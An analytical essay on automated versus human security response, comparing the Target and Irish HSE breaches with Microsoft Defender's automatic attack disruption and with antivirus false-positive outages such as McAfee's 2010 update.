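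That morning, 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled at least some services. Radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres. Laboratory staff worked from handwritten forms, and four maternity hospitals lost access to their electronic records. One surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation. Emergency care continued. PwC found too little data to measure the harm to patients, partly because hospitals still had a backlog of paper records and partly because the pandemic was also disrupting care.

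The HSE refused to pay a ransom, but the attackers posted a decryption key on 20 May. Even with the key, staff needed about three months to decrypt all the servers. The Irish Sun (2021) put the cost at €100 million, including replacing 30,000 devices. That figure dates from seven months after the attack, before much of the spending had occurred.

### How much action would have been enough

Someone at Target could have disconnected the server that both products had flagged. If that had been a mistake, the business would have lost the use of the server until someone reconnected it. If the data began to leave on Monday 2 December, and only during the hours in the Senate timeline, none of it left before 10 a.m. that day, so Target's staff had at least 34 hours to act after Saturday's alarms.

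Some card data may already have left Target's network by the time of the 2 December alarms. The attackers updated their malware just before midnight that day, several hours after the day's transmission window had closed. Bloomberg Businessweek, however, wrote that the alarms of both 30 November and 2 December came before the attackers began transmitting card data.

Disconnecting the server would have stopped the attackers from sending the stolen card details out through it. The details were of little use to them inside Target's network, so this would have given staff time to find the rest of the attack. The malware on the tills would still have copied cards, and the attackers could have tried to send the data through another machine.

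The HSE had much longer to respond. On 31 March it could have disconnected a single workstation. If the alarm had been false, one employee would have lost the use of a computer for a day or so. The attackers reached the servers 37 days after that date and ran the ransomware 44 days after it.

To contain the attack on 7 May, six to seven days before the ransomware ran, the HSE would have had to isolate six servers and lock the administrator accounts that the attackers were using. Both steps are reversible, but either could have interrupted services that hospitals relied on.

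When Beaumont's warning arrived late on 12 May, the HSE had about 25 hours left to respond. In its own response, the hospital reset the passwords of 4,500 accounts, changed its firewall settings and used its existing security software to contain the intruders. By then, the HSE would have needed to do something similar across a much larger network.

After 1 a.m. on 14 May, the only practical option was to disconnect everything. Staff could also reverse that decision, but it stopped healthy systems along with infected ones. Because the HSE had delayed, it now had to decide whether to disconnect a national health service rather than one workstation. When an attack is detected but nobody has the authority, or feels the duty, to act on it, the main problem is that the smallest action that would work keeps getting larger, and so does the harm it would do if the alarm were false.

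During most of both attacks, people had hours, days or weeks to decide, so software did not strictly need to act on its own. That changed at the HSE at 1 a.m. on 14 May, when the ransomware started to encrypt files. It ran for nearly two hours before anyone reported a problem and for more than four hours before staff decided to disconnect the network. Nobody watched the HSE's antivirus alerts around the clock, so only software could have intervened in time.

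### Whether automatic blocking would have stopped the attackers

Unlike the HSE's antivirus software, Beaumont's deleted malware from several systems on 11 May. Yet investigators found that the attackers were browsing folders and opening files at the hospital the next day. The deletions had removed some of their tools, but they still had access to the network. Beaumont escaped the ransomware after people responded to the alarms and brought in outside help.

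Blocking on the first HSE workstation would probably have had a similar result. On 23 March, eight days before the antivirus software detected their tools, the attackers set up a way to keep their access to the workstation. If the software had blocked Mimikatz, they might have needed longer to obtain administrators' passwords. The software had not been updated for more than a year, so it would not have been difficult for them to try a tool it did not recognise. PwC regards antivirus software alone as insufficient against ransomware groups, whatever its settings.

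The same doubt applies to automatic deletion at Target. FireEye's product would presumably have removed each version of the malware as it arrived. But the attackers installed five versions in four days, so they could reach the server whenever they liked, and they might eventually have installed one that the product missed.

Automatic action can make things worse if people assume it has solved the problem. When Hospital C asked about its Cobalt Strike alerts, its supplier answered that the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. The hospital did not investigate, and four days later the ransomware ran on its systems.

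The Department of Health provides the best evidence for blocking. After the warning of 13 May, its response firm installed endpoint detection and response software, which watches how programs behave on each computer and can stop them. On the vast majority of the department's systems, this software blocked the ransomware itself rather than one of the tools used earlier in the attack. However, the software was installed only because people had reacted to an alarm the same day, and they were still working on the attack, so it is unclear how much of the result was due to the software and how much to them.

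PwC concludes that the HSE would probably have avoided widespread encryption if it had responded as Beaumont and the department did. PwC does not claim that changing the antivirus settings would probably have had the same result.

Isolating the workstation on 31 March would have been more useful than deleting the malware, because it would have shut out anyone using the machine, even through access that the antivirus software had not detected. But it might only have delayed the attack, since the attackers might have turned to one of the other HSE workstations that the same email campaign had infected since November 2020. PwC found no evidence that those workstations played a part in the attack.

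### Why nobody stopped the attacks

No evidence shows whether any of the people who handled these alarms were tired. The Senate staff do not describe the shifts in Minneapolis, and Target told Bloomberg Businessweek only that its investigation was continuing, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Target missed important warnings before security breach*. Some of the alarms came on a holiday weekend or around midnight, when the team may have been tired or thinly staffed, but midnight in Minneapolis is late morning in Bangalore. The alarms also stayed relevant through several working days, so a team that missed them on Saturday night only because it was tired could have acted on Monday morning.

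Other explanations fit at least as well. Target had begun installing FireEye's product only six months earlier, so staff may not have learned which of its alarms to trust, or they may have had too many to read. The Minneapolis team may have assumed that the Bangalore team would follow up, while the Bangalore team thought its job was done once it had passed on the alert.

The exhaustion that PwC describes at the HSE mostly came after the attack. Health workers had been through four waves of Covid-19 before they had to manage without computers. Managers also identified a risk of burnout among the people restoring the systems, and introduced staff rotas. None of this shows that the person who read the supplier's email on 12 or 13 May was tired. PwC attributes the poor response to a lack of expertise and the absence of a procedure for handling such alerts. Most of the security staff had backgrounds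 in general IT and did not understand what Cobalt Strike on several servers meant.

The ransomware encrypted the server that collected the HSE's antivirus alerts, and the HSE could not recover the server. So nobody can now establish which alerts reached the central console before 14 May, or whether anyone looked at the 31 March alert.

A fallback rule that calls a second person when an alarm goes unanswered might have worked on 7 May, when Cobalt Strike appeared on six servers and no one at the HSE noticed for five days. It might also have worked at Target if it counted an alarm as answered only when someone had investigated it, not when the Bangalore team forwarded it.

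It would not have changed the response to the emails of 12 and 13 May, because the HSE's staff replied to the first on the same day and acted on the second. They ran scans and asked for restarts, but neither removed the attackers. Rested staff with the same training might well have done the same. The HSE already had a contract with an outside firm for critical incidents but never called it. A rule that called the firm automatically whenever a known ransomware tool appeared on more than one server would not have depended on anyone at the HSE recognising the danger. The software could have isolated the servers, or at least the first workstation, until the firm had looked at them.

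## Microsoft Defender: containing an attack without waiting for an analyst

The software at Target and the HSE left the decision to people, who did not stop the attackers. In November 2022 Microsoft introduced a feature that acts without waiting for a person in Defender, its family of security products for companies' computers, accounts and email. The feature, called automatic attack disruption, cuts off the accounts and computers an attacker is using and tells the security staff afterwards. In October 2023 Microsoft extended it to customers who have only the part of Defender that protects individual computers. It is on by default and works at any hour.

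This is an "act, then report" system, triggered by evidence of an attack rather than by anything about the operator. Defender responds the same way whether the distributor's analyst is asleep, overloaded or away from her desk.

### From scattered signals to one incident

Microsoft's documentation divides the process into three stages. Defender first combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into an incident, a record of everything that seems to belong to one attack. It then identifies the accounts and computers that the attacker controls and is using to spread, and finally cuts them off.

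*Defender XDR Automatic Attack Disruption* (Partyka, 2024) gives an example that combines three signals from different products: a user clicked a link in an email, the user's computer connected to a certain internet address, and there was a risky sign-in to an account from the same address. Clicking links and signing in from new places are common, but this combination suggests that the user has typed a password into a fake sign-in page and that someone else is now using it.

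Combining signals makes an alarm more reliable. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, and an alarm from it has about a 1% chance of being real. If a second detector of the same quality flags the same event, the chance rises to about 50%, and with a third it reaches 99%. This holds only if the detectors make mistakes independently. An IT administrator who resets passwords, scans the network and connects to a dozen servers during overnight maintenance could set off all three.

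Gathering this evidence takes time. Microsoft gives a timeline for an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team, in which a user opened a malicious file that downloaded more malware. Two detectors raised alarms at 9:23:20, and Defender finished isolating the computer 128 seconds later without any action by an analyst. It took 102 seconds to select isolation, 14 to start it and 12 to complete it.

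That is fast enough to stop the average intruder in CrowdStrike's figures from reaching another machine, but too slow to stop the fastest. Most of the delay came before the decision, so Microsoft probably couldn't shorten it much without acting on less evidence, which would mean more mistakes.

### What each action blocks

Defender can apply a block at the attacker's computer, at the computers around it or at the account, and the choice determines how much else stops working.

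| Action | What Defender blocks | What keeps working | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain device | Traffic between the suspect computer and computers that run Defender | The suspect computer, and its connections to anything without Defender | Staff release it |
| Contain user | The account's remote sign-ins, file access and remote control on computers that run Defender | The account itself, and legitimate traffic | Automatically within five days, or earlier if staff undo it |
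| Disable account | Use of the account | The person's computer and other people's accounts | Staff re-enable it |
| Isolate device | Almost all of the computer's network traffic | Programs on the computer, its link to Defender and any services the owner has exempted | Automatically after a set time, or earlier if staff release it |
| Contain critical server | Certain ports and directions of traffic | The server's essential functions | Staff release it |

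In Defender, "contain" and "isolate" mean different things. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), an independent analysis, explains that when Defender contains a device, neighbouring protected computers block communication with it. This works even against an old machine that cannot run Defender, but a laptop in a café, with no protected neighbours, can still communicate with the attacker. When Defender isolates a device, the software on that device cuts the connection, wherever the device is.

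Neither action always takes effect immediately. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, the details of a newly contained device can take up to five minutes to reach the other computers. If a device is offline when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days.

The two actions against accounts differ in a similar way. Disabling an account changes its entry in the central directory that the whole company uses to check sign-ins. This stops an attacker from using the mailbox, for example to send fraudulent invoices, but Microsoft points out that an attacker who already controls the directory can reverse the change. Containing a user instead makes every protected computer block the account, so it works even against an administrator account that could normally open everything. The attackers at the HSE used administrators' accounts to reach its servers,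 and containing a user is meant to stop that kind of movement.

### Limits that follow the cost of a mistake

Full automatic isolation is the newest of these actions. Microsoft released it in May 2026 as a preview, a test version that customers can already use. It covers only end-user workstations, such as the clerk's laptop. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that isolation ends automatically after a set period, or sooner if staff end it.

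Servers get narrower blocks because a mistake there would affect many more people. If Defender fully isolated a domain controller, the server that checks sign-ins, employees across the company could be unable to log in. According to AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, Defender instead restricts only the functions an attacker is abusing and leaves the rest running, both on domain controllers and on the servers that look up and assign network addresses. But an attacker who finds another route through the functions still running may be able to continue.

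Microsoft also argues that critical systems produce less unusual but harmless activity, so a detection there is more likely to be genuine. This may be true of a server that does the same few things all day, but it is less convincing for servers where administrators often do unusual work at night.

Defender also adjusts its actions to how certain the danger is. A newer feature, predictive shielding, acts on accounts and computers that an attack has not reached but probably will. When it contains a user, it blocks new connections but does not end existing ones, so a person contained by mistake can at least finish work already open. It can also temporarily stop new centrally managed settings from reaching a high-risk computer, since attackers can use such settings to distribute ransomware.

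#### Exclusions

Owners can exempt particular users, groups of devices and internet addresses from automatic containment. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against this because Defender will not cut off an exempted asset in a real attack. To opt out altogether, a customer has to open a support case and explain why. The customer then still receives the alerts, but Defender takes no automatic action, much as at Target and the HSE.

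One setting could mislead a company that wants its analysts to make the final decision. For each group of devices, the owner can choose a fully automatic level, one of several "semi" levels at which some or all repairs require approval, or no automated response. But according to Microsoft's setup guide, attack disruption can act without approval at the semi levels too, so it could cut off a computer before an analyst had decided anything. To prevent that, the company would have to choose no automated response, which also turns off automatic investigation for that group.

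The computer that controls the distributor's cold stores is the obvious candidate for an exemption. trackr.live argues that the business should draw up the list of exemptions, because security staff alone cannot judge which interruptions it can tolerate. The distributor would also need a person on call for alarms about the exempted computer, since Defender would not act on them.

#### Undoing an action at night

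Staff can undo every automatic action, but those on duty may not have the necessary permissions. Releasing a contained user requires the Global Administrator role, which Microsoft advises customers to keep for emergencies, so a night analyst probably doesn't have it. If Defender contained the wrong person at 4 a.m., the analyst would have to wake someone with that role or leave the block in place until morning.

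An isolated computer that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may lose its link to Defender, and some computers behind web proxies may not recover from isolation. Microsoft provides a script that forces an unresponsive computer out of isolation, but it works only on certain versions of Windows. Users of non-Windows computers get no message explaining the isolation and find only that the network has stopped working.

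Undoing a correct action is dangerous too. Microsoft warns that an attacker may resume the attack if staff release an account or computer before they finish investigating. A tired analyst could make this mistake at 4 a.m., especially if the clerk's manager is on the phone demanding the laptop back. Because the containment holds in the meantime, a company could leave the release to a rested colleague if it can tolerate the interruption until then.

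If that colleague never looks, a contained account returns to normal within five days, whether or not anyone has removed the attacker. Five days covers a long weekend, but the expiry doesn't mean the account is safe. Actions that expire therefore risk letting an attacker back in. A disabled account stays disabled until someone re-enables it, which risks locking out an innocent person indefinitely.

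Security teams usually re-enable disabled accounts after investigating, but *Level up your defense* (eyalh, 2025) describes a case in which 44% were still disabled two weeks later. Microsoft concludes that nobody needed these accounts any more and that disabling them made the organisation safer. That is plausible, especially in education, where Microsoft finds such attacks more common and students leave every year. But accounts could also stay disabled because nobody had reviewed them, and the percentage alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

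Other software can undo Defender's actions without anyone deciding to. Some companies run a program that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account. Microsoft warns that such a program could turn a disabled account back on while the attack continues.

### What 99% confidence means

Microsoft says that Defender maintains a confidence level of 99% or higher for containment actions, based on production data. Microsoft defines confidence as the precision of Defender's detectors, which is the share of their alarms that are correct. If Defender contained 100 accounts and one was harmless, its precision would be 99%.

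Precision differs from the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless accounts that Defender wrongly contains. If those 100 containments took place in a company with 10,000 accounts, one mistake among 9,901 harmless accounts would be a false-positive rate of about 0.01%. Precision also leaves out the attacks that Defender misses, so a detector that acted only once a year, on the most obvious attack, would have perfect precision.

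Microsoft calculates the figure itself, partly from its own experts' judgement of which incidents were real. It first runs new detectors in audit mode, where it can check their alarms without containing anything, and releases only those that meet its requirements. These precautions are sensible, but the figure describes Microsoft's detectors in general. According to trackr.live, the mistakes a customer sees will also depend on what people normally do on its network. Employees who hire testers to imitate attackers, or who administer servers at odd hours, could encounter more mistakes.

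A second figure makes the claim harder to interpret. In a promotional article, Microsoft writes that attack disruption acts only after Defender has reached "above 99.99% confidence" that an attack is present. If both percentages measured precision, the first would allow up to one mistake in 100 actions and the second at most one in 10,000. They may measure different things, but Microsoft does not explain the difference.

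The article is also the source of the widely repeated figure of 35,000 disrupted incidents a month. Microsoft says that it disrupts this many, but doesn't attribute them specifically to automatic attack disruption, and other parts of Defender also block attacks. If automatic attack disruption had stopped them all, a 1% error rate would mean about 350 wrong containments a month across Microsoft's customers, and a 0.01% rate would mean three or four.

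The article's other figures support this. Microsoft says it disabled or contained 120,000 accounts over six months, or 20,000 a month. If the periods match, thousands of the 35,000 monthly incidents must have involved no action against an account. If 1% of those 20,000 actions were mistakes, about 200 people a month would wrongly lose access. The article also claims that a customer's likelihood of having devices encrypted fell by 300%, but a likelihood cannot fall by more than 100%, so none of its numbers is strong evidence.

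At 99% precision, the number of mistakes a customer sees depends on how often Defender acts. A company where it acts twice a year could expect one mistake in 50 years, while a university with 1,000 actions a year could expect about ten a year. Customers who have seen only a few actions therefore can't judge the precision well from experience. When mtcsb, a customer on Microsoft's forum, asked how to switch off the automatic actions against accounts, another user replied that the feature had seldom triggered for them and had always been right. Even if one in 100 actions were wrong, someone who had seen ten would have a 90% chance of having seen no mistake.

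High precision also delays the response. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which Defender raised alerts on the first day, when the intruder was exploring the network and guessing passwords, but did not cut off any accounts until the second. By then the intruder had obtained the credentials of several powerful accounts and created new accounts on some computers. Defender acted against five accounts and blocked thousands of attempts to sign in. With a lower threshold, Defender might have stopped the intruder a day earlier, but it would also have cut off more harmless users at other companies.

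### Microsoft's own case accounts

In October 2023 Microsoft published two detailed accounts of attacks that Defender had contained. The first attack began at about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August, at a medical research lab. The attackers used a computer that did not run Defender to reset the password of the lab's default administrator account. Within minutes they were scanning the network for shared files. They connected to a database server, where they tried to disable the security software and ran tools that steal passwords. Defender contained the administrator account, and every computer that supported the feature immediately blocked the account from accessing files.

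Microsoft gave two conflicting accounts of what happened next. In its announcement, it wrote that the lab's analysts "didn't even have to lift a finger". In a longer account, it wrote that analysts ended the attackers' sessions on two servers and disabled the administrator account, and it stressed that this work was necessary to evict the attackers. The longer account is more credible because it is detailed and less flattering to the product. Microsoft does not say when the analysts took over, so it is unclear whether they would have been too late without Defender.

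The second attack, on an industrial engineering company on a Sunday evening in June 2023, is a clearer case of the system needing to act on its own. About half an hour after they began, the attackers tried to encrypt the company's computers from a machine that did not run Defender. Defender had already contained the account they were using, so the attempt failed on the protected computers. An analyst woken from sleep might need that half hour just to become alert. The attackers tried again with other accounts later that day, and Defender blocked those too.

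In both attacks, the attackers worked from computers that Defender could not monitor because it was not installed on them. Containing a user also protects only the computers that run Defender. A company with Defender on half of its computers would get less than half the benefit if attackers could work safely from the other half.

Microsoft's account of an attack on a multinational in early 2024 comes closer to a comparison. The company had Defender on about 2,100 user devices and another vendor's product on about 1,000 servers. In the second of two waves, Defender prevented encryption on more than 99% of the devices running it, while the attackers encrypted all of the servers. But the two groups differed in more than their security software. Attackers often concentrate on servers, and Microsoft does not describe how the company had configured the other product, which may have been set to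 report attacks without blocking them.

In another case Microsoft describes, Defender blocked an administrator account too late to prevent serious damage. The attacker had already obtained the credentials of the entire company directory and gained access to its mailboxes. After the block, the attacker tried to reset the passwords of that account and others. Defender had cut off one account, but people still had to find everything else the attacker had access to.

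Microsoft, which sells the product, selected all these examples. Its 2023 totals also come from internal data. Microsoft claims that attack disruption saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption attempts and spared more than 6,500 devices between August and October of that year. According to trackr.live, Microsoft has published no overall false-positive rate or overall measure of how much sooner attacks end. The cases show that the feature can stop an attack at night without an analyst, but not how often it fails to or how often it stops something harmless.

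### When the containment itself causes trouble

Analysts can mistake a correct automatic containment for an attack. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports an incident from spring 2025, described by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute. An employee typed a password into a malicious website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several computers. The analysts did not realise that their own software was doing this, so they thought an attacker was spreading through the network and called in senior management.

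Defender had acted correctly, but the "report" step of "act, then report" had failed. Microsoft marks such incidents with a yellow banner and a tag and can notify customers by email, but none of this helps an analyst who first hears about the problem from employees who can't log in. A phone call telling the analyst on duty that Defender had disabled the account, and why, might have prevented the emergency. Such a call would matter more at 4 a.m., when the analyst has fewer colleagues to ask.

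Enriquez also tested whether an attacker could turn the feature against its owner. In a laboratory network with 18 user accounts, he imitated an attacker's behaviour across many accounts until Defender's confidence was high enough to trigger the feature. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, which left nobody able to manage the network. Microsoft declined to comment on the research.

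The test used a small network that one student built for it, so it does not show that a large company with well-chosen exemptions would lose every account. An attacker would also need to be able to act through many accounts first. Still, each of the 18 decisions may have been correct by Defender's own standard, since every account was behaving as if an attacker controlled it. High precision on individual actions does not limit the damage they do together.

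A company could reduce the risk by exempting one emergency administrator account, with a password that nobody uses day to day. Defender could not contain that account if an attacker obtained the password, so the company would have to watch it closely. Microsoft could also cap the number of accounts Defender may disable before a human must approve more. A large attack would reach the cap quickly, perhaps when no human was available, so Defender would need a fallback, such as containing users on individual computers rather than disabling their accounts.

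Microsoft continues to extend Defender's automation. In September, *Reimagining the SOC for the agentic era in Microsoft Defender* (Lefferts, 2026) announced ISOC, a product that combines alert collection and threat protection as a base for AI agents in security work. Releasebot's *Microsoft Defender XDR Updates & Release Notes* lists a November 2026 preview that detects and disrupts attempts to trick people into giving attackers access to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Such an assistant may have access to a company's code, so a mistaken block could stop a programmer's work.

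### Letting the hour decide

Darktrace, a rival security company, justifies autonomous action on the grounds that most ransomware attacks come outside working hours, which is consistent with Sophos's figures. It also presents three attacks that its software stopped when security teams were out of the office or unable to react in time. Darktrace selected these examples itself, as Microsoft did with its own.

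A company persuaded by this argument might let software act alone at night but require approval during the day. Microsoft's exemptions, however, depend on the user, device or address rather than the hour. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a separate product that isolates computers on which Defender has found a serious infection. Customers choose whether it does this automatically or only after an administrator approves. A company could follow the timetable suggested earlier for the distributor by changing this setting at the start and end of each working day.

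The disruption caused by a wrong action also varies with the hour, and the pattern differs between machines. If Defender wrongly isolates an office laptop at 11 p.m., it may disrupt nothing until the owner arrives the next morning. At 11 a.m. it interrupts someone's work at once, but the owner can phone the help desk and have the laptop reconnected within minutes. The distributor's warehouse computers are busiest before dawn, when the clerks prepare the day's deliveries, so a timetable built around office hours would let the software act alone when isolating those computers would be most disruptive.

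Requiring approval during the day also assumes somebody will give it. Target's alarms went unanswered through several working days, and the HSE's staff were at work when they misjudged the supplier's emails. Under an "act unless stopped" rule, the system could give the analyst five minutes to veto an action during the day, then go ahead if nobody answered. The same rule could run all night with a shorter wait on an ordinary workstation, provided the help desk has a release button and is allowed to use it.

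## Protective software that disabled healthy computers

When Defender contains the wrong account, one person loses access until somebody restores it. Antivirus software has made far bigger mistakes. It compares the files on a computer with rules that describe known malware, and vendors send new rules almost daily. One wrong rule can remove the same harmless file from thousands of computers before an analyst has read an alarm.

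### McAfee's update of 21 April 2010

The security company McAfee released such a rule at 9 a.m. US Eastern time on a Wednesday, according to Svensson's Associated Press report, *McAfee Antivirus Program Goes Berserk, Freezes PCs*. McAfee wrote it to catch W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows' own program files. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the rule also matched svchost.exe, a healthy file that Windows uses to run background services such as networking. Malware often injects itself into this process, as Krebs on Security (2010) points out, so antivirus software can't ignore it.

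McAfee's software quarantined the file, moving it to a place where Windows could not run it. According to a Microsoft alert, *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (Newton, 2010), some computers then shut down or crashed, and others kept running without a network connection. Many restarted over and over.

The lost connection made repair slow. Large organisations control their antivirus software from a central server, which had helped to spread the bad rule quickly. The server could not take the rule back because the damaged computers were no longer on the network (Bruneau, 2010, *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*). The company's instructions, reprinted in ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), were to download a repair tool on a working computer, copy it to a portable drive and carry it to each damaged computer. But Windows also needed svchost.exe to use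 USB drives, according to BetaNews' *One very false positive*. One administrator told Bruneau that he had repaired some computers remotely with a script that ran at startup, but this worked only where svchost.exe was still in place.

The McAfee update took down about 8,000 of 25,000 computers at the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, according to Reed (2010) in *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System*. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* cites an estimate of 30 minutes' work to repair each computer. At that rate, repairing 8,000 would take 4,000 hours, or a week's work for 100 people. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), an IT worker's account of a meeting with a McAfee engineer, says outages lasted from a few hours to a few days.

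Other organisations had to turn people away. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating non-trauma patients in their emergency rooms, Svensson reports. The Australian supermarket chain Coles lost the use of 10% of its tills and closed stores in two states (Nthoiwa, 2010, *McAfee bug hits supermarket*).

McAfee said the update had affected less than half a percent of its business customers, while outsiders guessed that it had hit up to 300,000 computers. Both could be right, because one customer may own many computers. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* cites a report that a single multinational had 50,000 computers fail.

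#### Whether a human would have caught it

Requiring a human to approve each quarantine might not have saved the first computers. The alarm named a known virus in a place where malware often hides, so an analyst, tired or not, would probably have approved. Peter Juvinall, a systems administrator at Illinois State University, told Svensson that he at first thought a virus was causing the failures. But an analyst who saw the first few computers fail after she approved the quarantines would have had a reason to stop.

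A test before release should have caught the mistake easily. An analyst in ITBusiness.ca estimated that Service Pack 3 ran on about half of business computers. McAfee did test its updates, but Jason reports that an engineer had changed the test computers to match those of a defence customer, and nobody had changed them back. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) quotes McAfee admitting that it had not tested Service Pack 3 with one version of its product.

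### Deleted shortcuts and missing certificates

Microsoft made a similar mistake on 13 January 2023. Defender has an optional rule that stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. According to Microsoft's own account, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), the rule matched the wrong files after an update, and Defender deleted them. Most were shortcuts, the icons people click to open programs.

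The computers still worked, so administrators could send out repairs over the network, but Microsoft warned that its corrected update did not restore deleted shortcuts. Microsoft published a script that recreated some of them. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users had trouble with Microsoft's fix and wrote their own.

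Anyone asked to approve the deletions would probably have noticed that the rule was mistaking start-menu icons for Office macros. Customers who ran the rule in audit mode, which only records what the rule would have blocked, lost nothing. The HSE's antivirus software was in a similar mode in 2021, and the results were much worse.

The most recent serious case began with an update on 30 April 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender flagged DigiCert root certificates as malicious. Windows uses root certificates to check that websites and programs are genuine, so without them it may warn people about safe websites or reject legitimate software. According to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026), Defender quarantined two of the certificates, and a later update restored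 them. The repair could be made remotely because the computers could still receive updates.

An attacker had earlier stolen codes from DigiCert and used them to obtain 60 certificates for signing programs. Some of these certificates were then used to sign malware. A volunteer on the support forum of Microsoft (2026) quoted a report that the company had responded quickly to the stolen certificates with a rule that was too broad. Microsoft had not confirmed this when iTnews reported the case. If the report is right, there was time for a human check. The security researcher Florian Roth noted that DigiCert had revoked the last stolen certificate on 17 April, 13 days before the update, so a few more hours of testing would probably have added little risk.

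Some mistakes leave nothing to repair on the computer. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a Defender feature that checks web addresses blocked ordinary Google links. The feature had not removed anything from users' machines, so Microsoft should be able to end such a block by correcting its own classification.

### One rule on every machine at once

A tired analyst errs on one alert at a time. Suppose analysts decide separately about 8,000 computers and wrongly disable one in 100, or about 80 in total. Now suppose protective software applies each new rule to all 8,000 computers, and one rule in 100 is wrong. The average is again 80 computers per rule, but the wrong rule disables all 8,000 at the same time.

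The same average number of failed computers can cause different amounts of damage. If only a few fail at a time, one technician can repair 80 in a 40-hour week while their owners borrow other machines. When most of the computers have failed, there are too few technicians and few machines left to borrow. About two thirds of Michigan's computers still worked, and its spokeswoman said that this was enough to keep patient care from suffering, although some staff had to share computers or use paper.

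Correlated errors are errors that occur together for the same reason. A precision figure such as Microsoft's 99% measures how many actions were wrong, but not whether they all happened on the same morning. People also make correlated errors if they follow the same faulty instructions or have the same gap in their training, as the HSE's staff did. But a person needs time to repeat a mistake 8,000 times and may notice it after the first few.

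### Provoking the defence

Even without a vendor's mistake, an attacker can cause harm by deliberately triggering a defence. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords to prevent guessing, so anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock her out by repeatedly entering wrong passwords. Someone who did this to every account could halt an organisation's work without breaking into anything, and might also lock out the administrators who could undo it. Enriquez exploited the same weakness when he got Defender to disable all 18 accounts in his laboratory, although he had to imitate an intruder rather than just mistype passwords.

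The risk depends on how easily an outsider can produce the signal and how much the response disables. Anyone can type a wrong password, so a wrong password should trigger only a mild response, such as a short wait before the next attempt. Before disabling an account, the system should require evidence that an attacker cannot produce without already having access.

Criminals take advantage of such failures, although nothing suggests that the thief at DigiCert meant to provoke Microsoft's mistake. After McAfee's update, criminals planted links to fake security software among the search results for a fix, according to The Register (2010).

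### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Staged release means installing an update on a few computers first and on the rest hours later. An anonymous reader of the SANS Internet Storm Center commented that their organisation did this in 2010 and escaped the McAfee failure. This is only one account, but Michigan's experience supports it. Staff there noticed the failures while the update was still spreading and stopped it remotely, which probably saved many of the other 17,000 computers.

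McAfee's engineer also suggested that customers could delay updates and let somebody else discover the faults. Jason objected, "What happens if everybody delays?" An organisation that tests updates on its own computers avoids this problem, but somebody has to approve each update. Some customers therefore asked McAfee for a timer that would release an update to everyone after, say, four hours in the test group.

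Such a timer releases the update unless someone stops it, so if the person watching the test group has fallen asleep, a bad update goes out on schedule. It would be safer to release the update only after every test computer has reported that it still works. In 2010 many damaged computers could not have reported anything, so this rule would have held the update back. It would not catch faults that appear after the computers have reported, and one expert told Dark Reading that some computers might fail only weeks later.

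A list of files that the software may never remove would have prevented the McAfee failure if it had included svchost.exe. McAfee planned such a list afterwards. The list should identify each file by the exact contents of its healthy version, because protecting a file by name would also protect malware using that name. Such a list protects only what its makers think to include, and they might not have thought of root certificates.

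Exempting whole machines is riskier, because malware can reach devices that seem safe from it. McAfee considered sparing single-purpose devices from constant updates if malware had no way to reach them. Exempting tills on that basis could have kept the Coles stores open, but three years later, attackers put malware on most of Target's tills.

The case for tested recovery is stronger because the three failures differed so much in how hard they were to repair. McAfee's central server could already roll back a bad update, but only on computers it could reach. Microsoft could restore the certificates in 2026 through the same channel that had delivered the mistake. An organisation can test recovery in advance by letting its software act on a spare computer and then trying to reverse the action remotely.

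The only support for capping the number of machines the software may act on is arithmetic. If McAfee's software had stopped after quarantining svchost.exe on 50 of Michigan's computers, repairs would have taken about 25 hours instead of 4,000. But each computer would have had to get permission from a central server before acting, which takes time and fails if an attacker cuts the connection.

A cap could also stop the software during a real attack, and an attacker might use decoys to use up the cap. The software therefore needs a fallback. Once it reaches the cap, it could call a human and meanwhile take only steps that staff can reverse remotely, such as most of Defender's containment actions.

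### The attacks that nobody counts

Defenders of automatic blocking can argue that its failures are much easier to see than its successes. The news covers a hospital that turns patients away, but not a virus that the software removed that morning. McAfee reminded its customers that it had protected them thousands of times. One customer answered, in a comment BetaNews quoted, that past performance was meaningless while he was looking at a fleet of rebooting machines. His anger is understandable, but customers need to know past performance when deciding whether to leave blocking on.

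Releasing updates quickly also has value. An eWeek columnist who had often criticised vendors for slow updates conceded after a McAfee failure that vendors could also release them too quickly. He still doubted that any vendor would wait as long as testers wanted, because a dangerous new threat could spread in the meantime.

Jason recalled only one failure of this kind in about four years and roughly 1,400 updates. If it took 4,000 hours to repair, as the estimate for Michigan suggests, that averages just under three hours per update. Installing updates immediately, rather than waiting four hours, would then be worth the risk if it saved more than three hours of cleaning up infections per update. Jason asked how many detections come from the newest rules, which would help to settle this.

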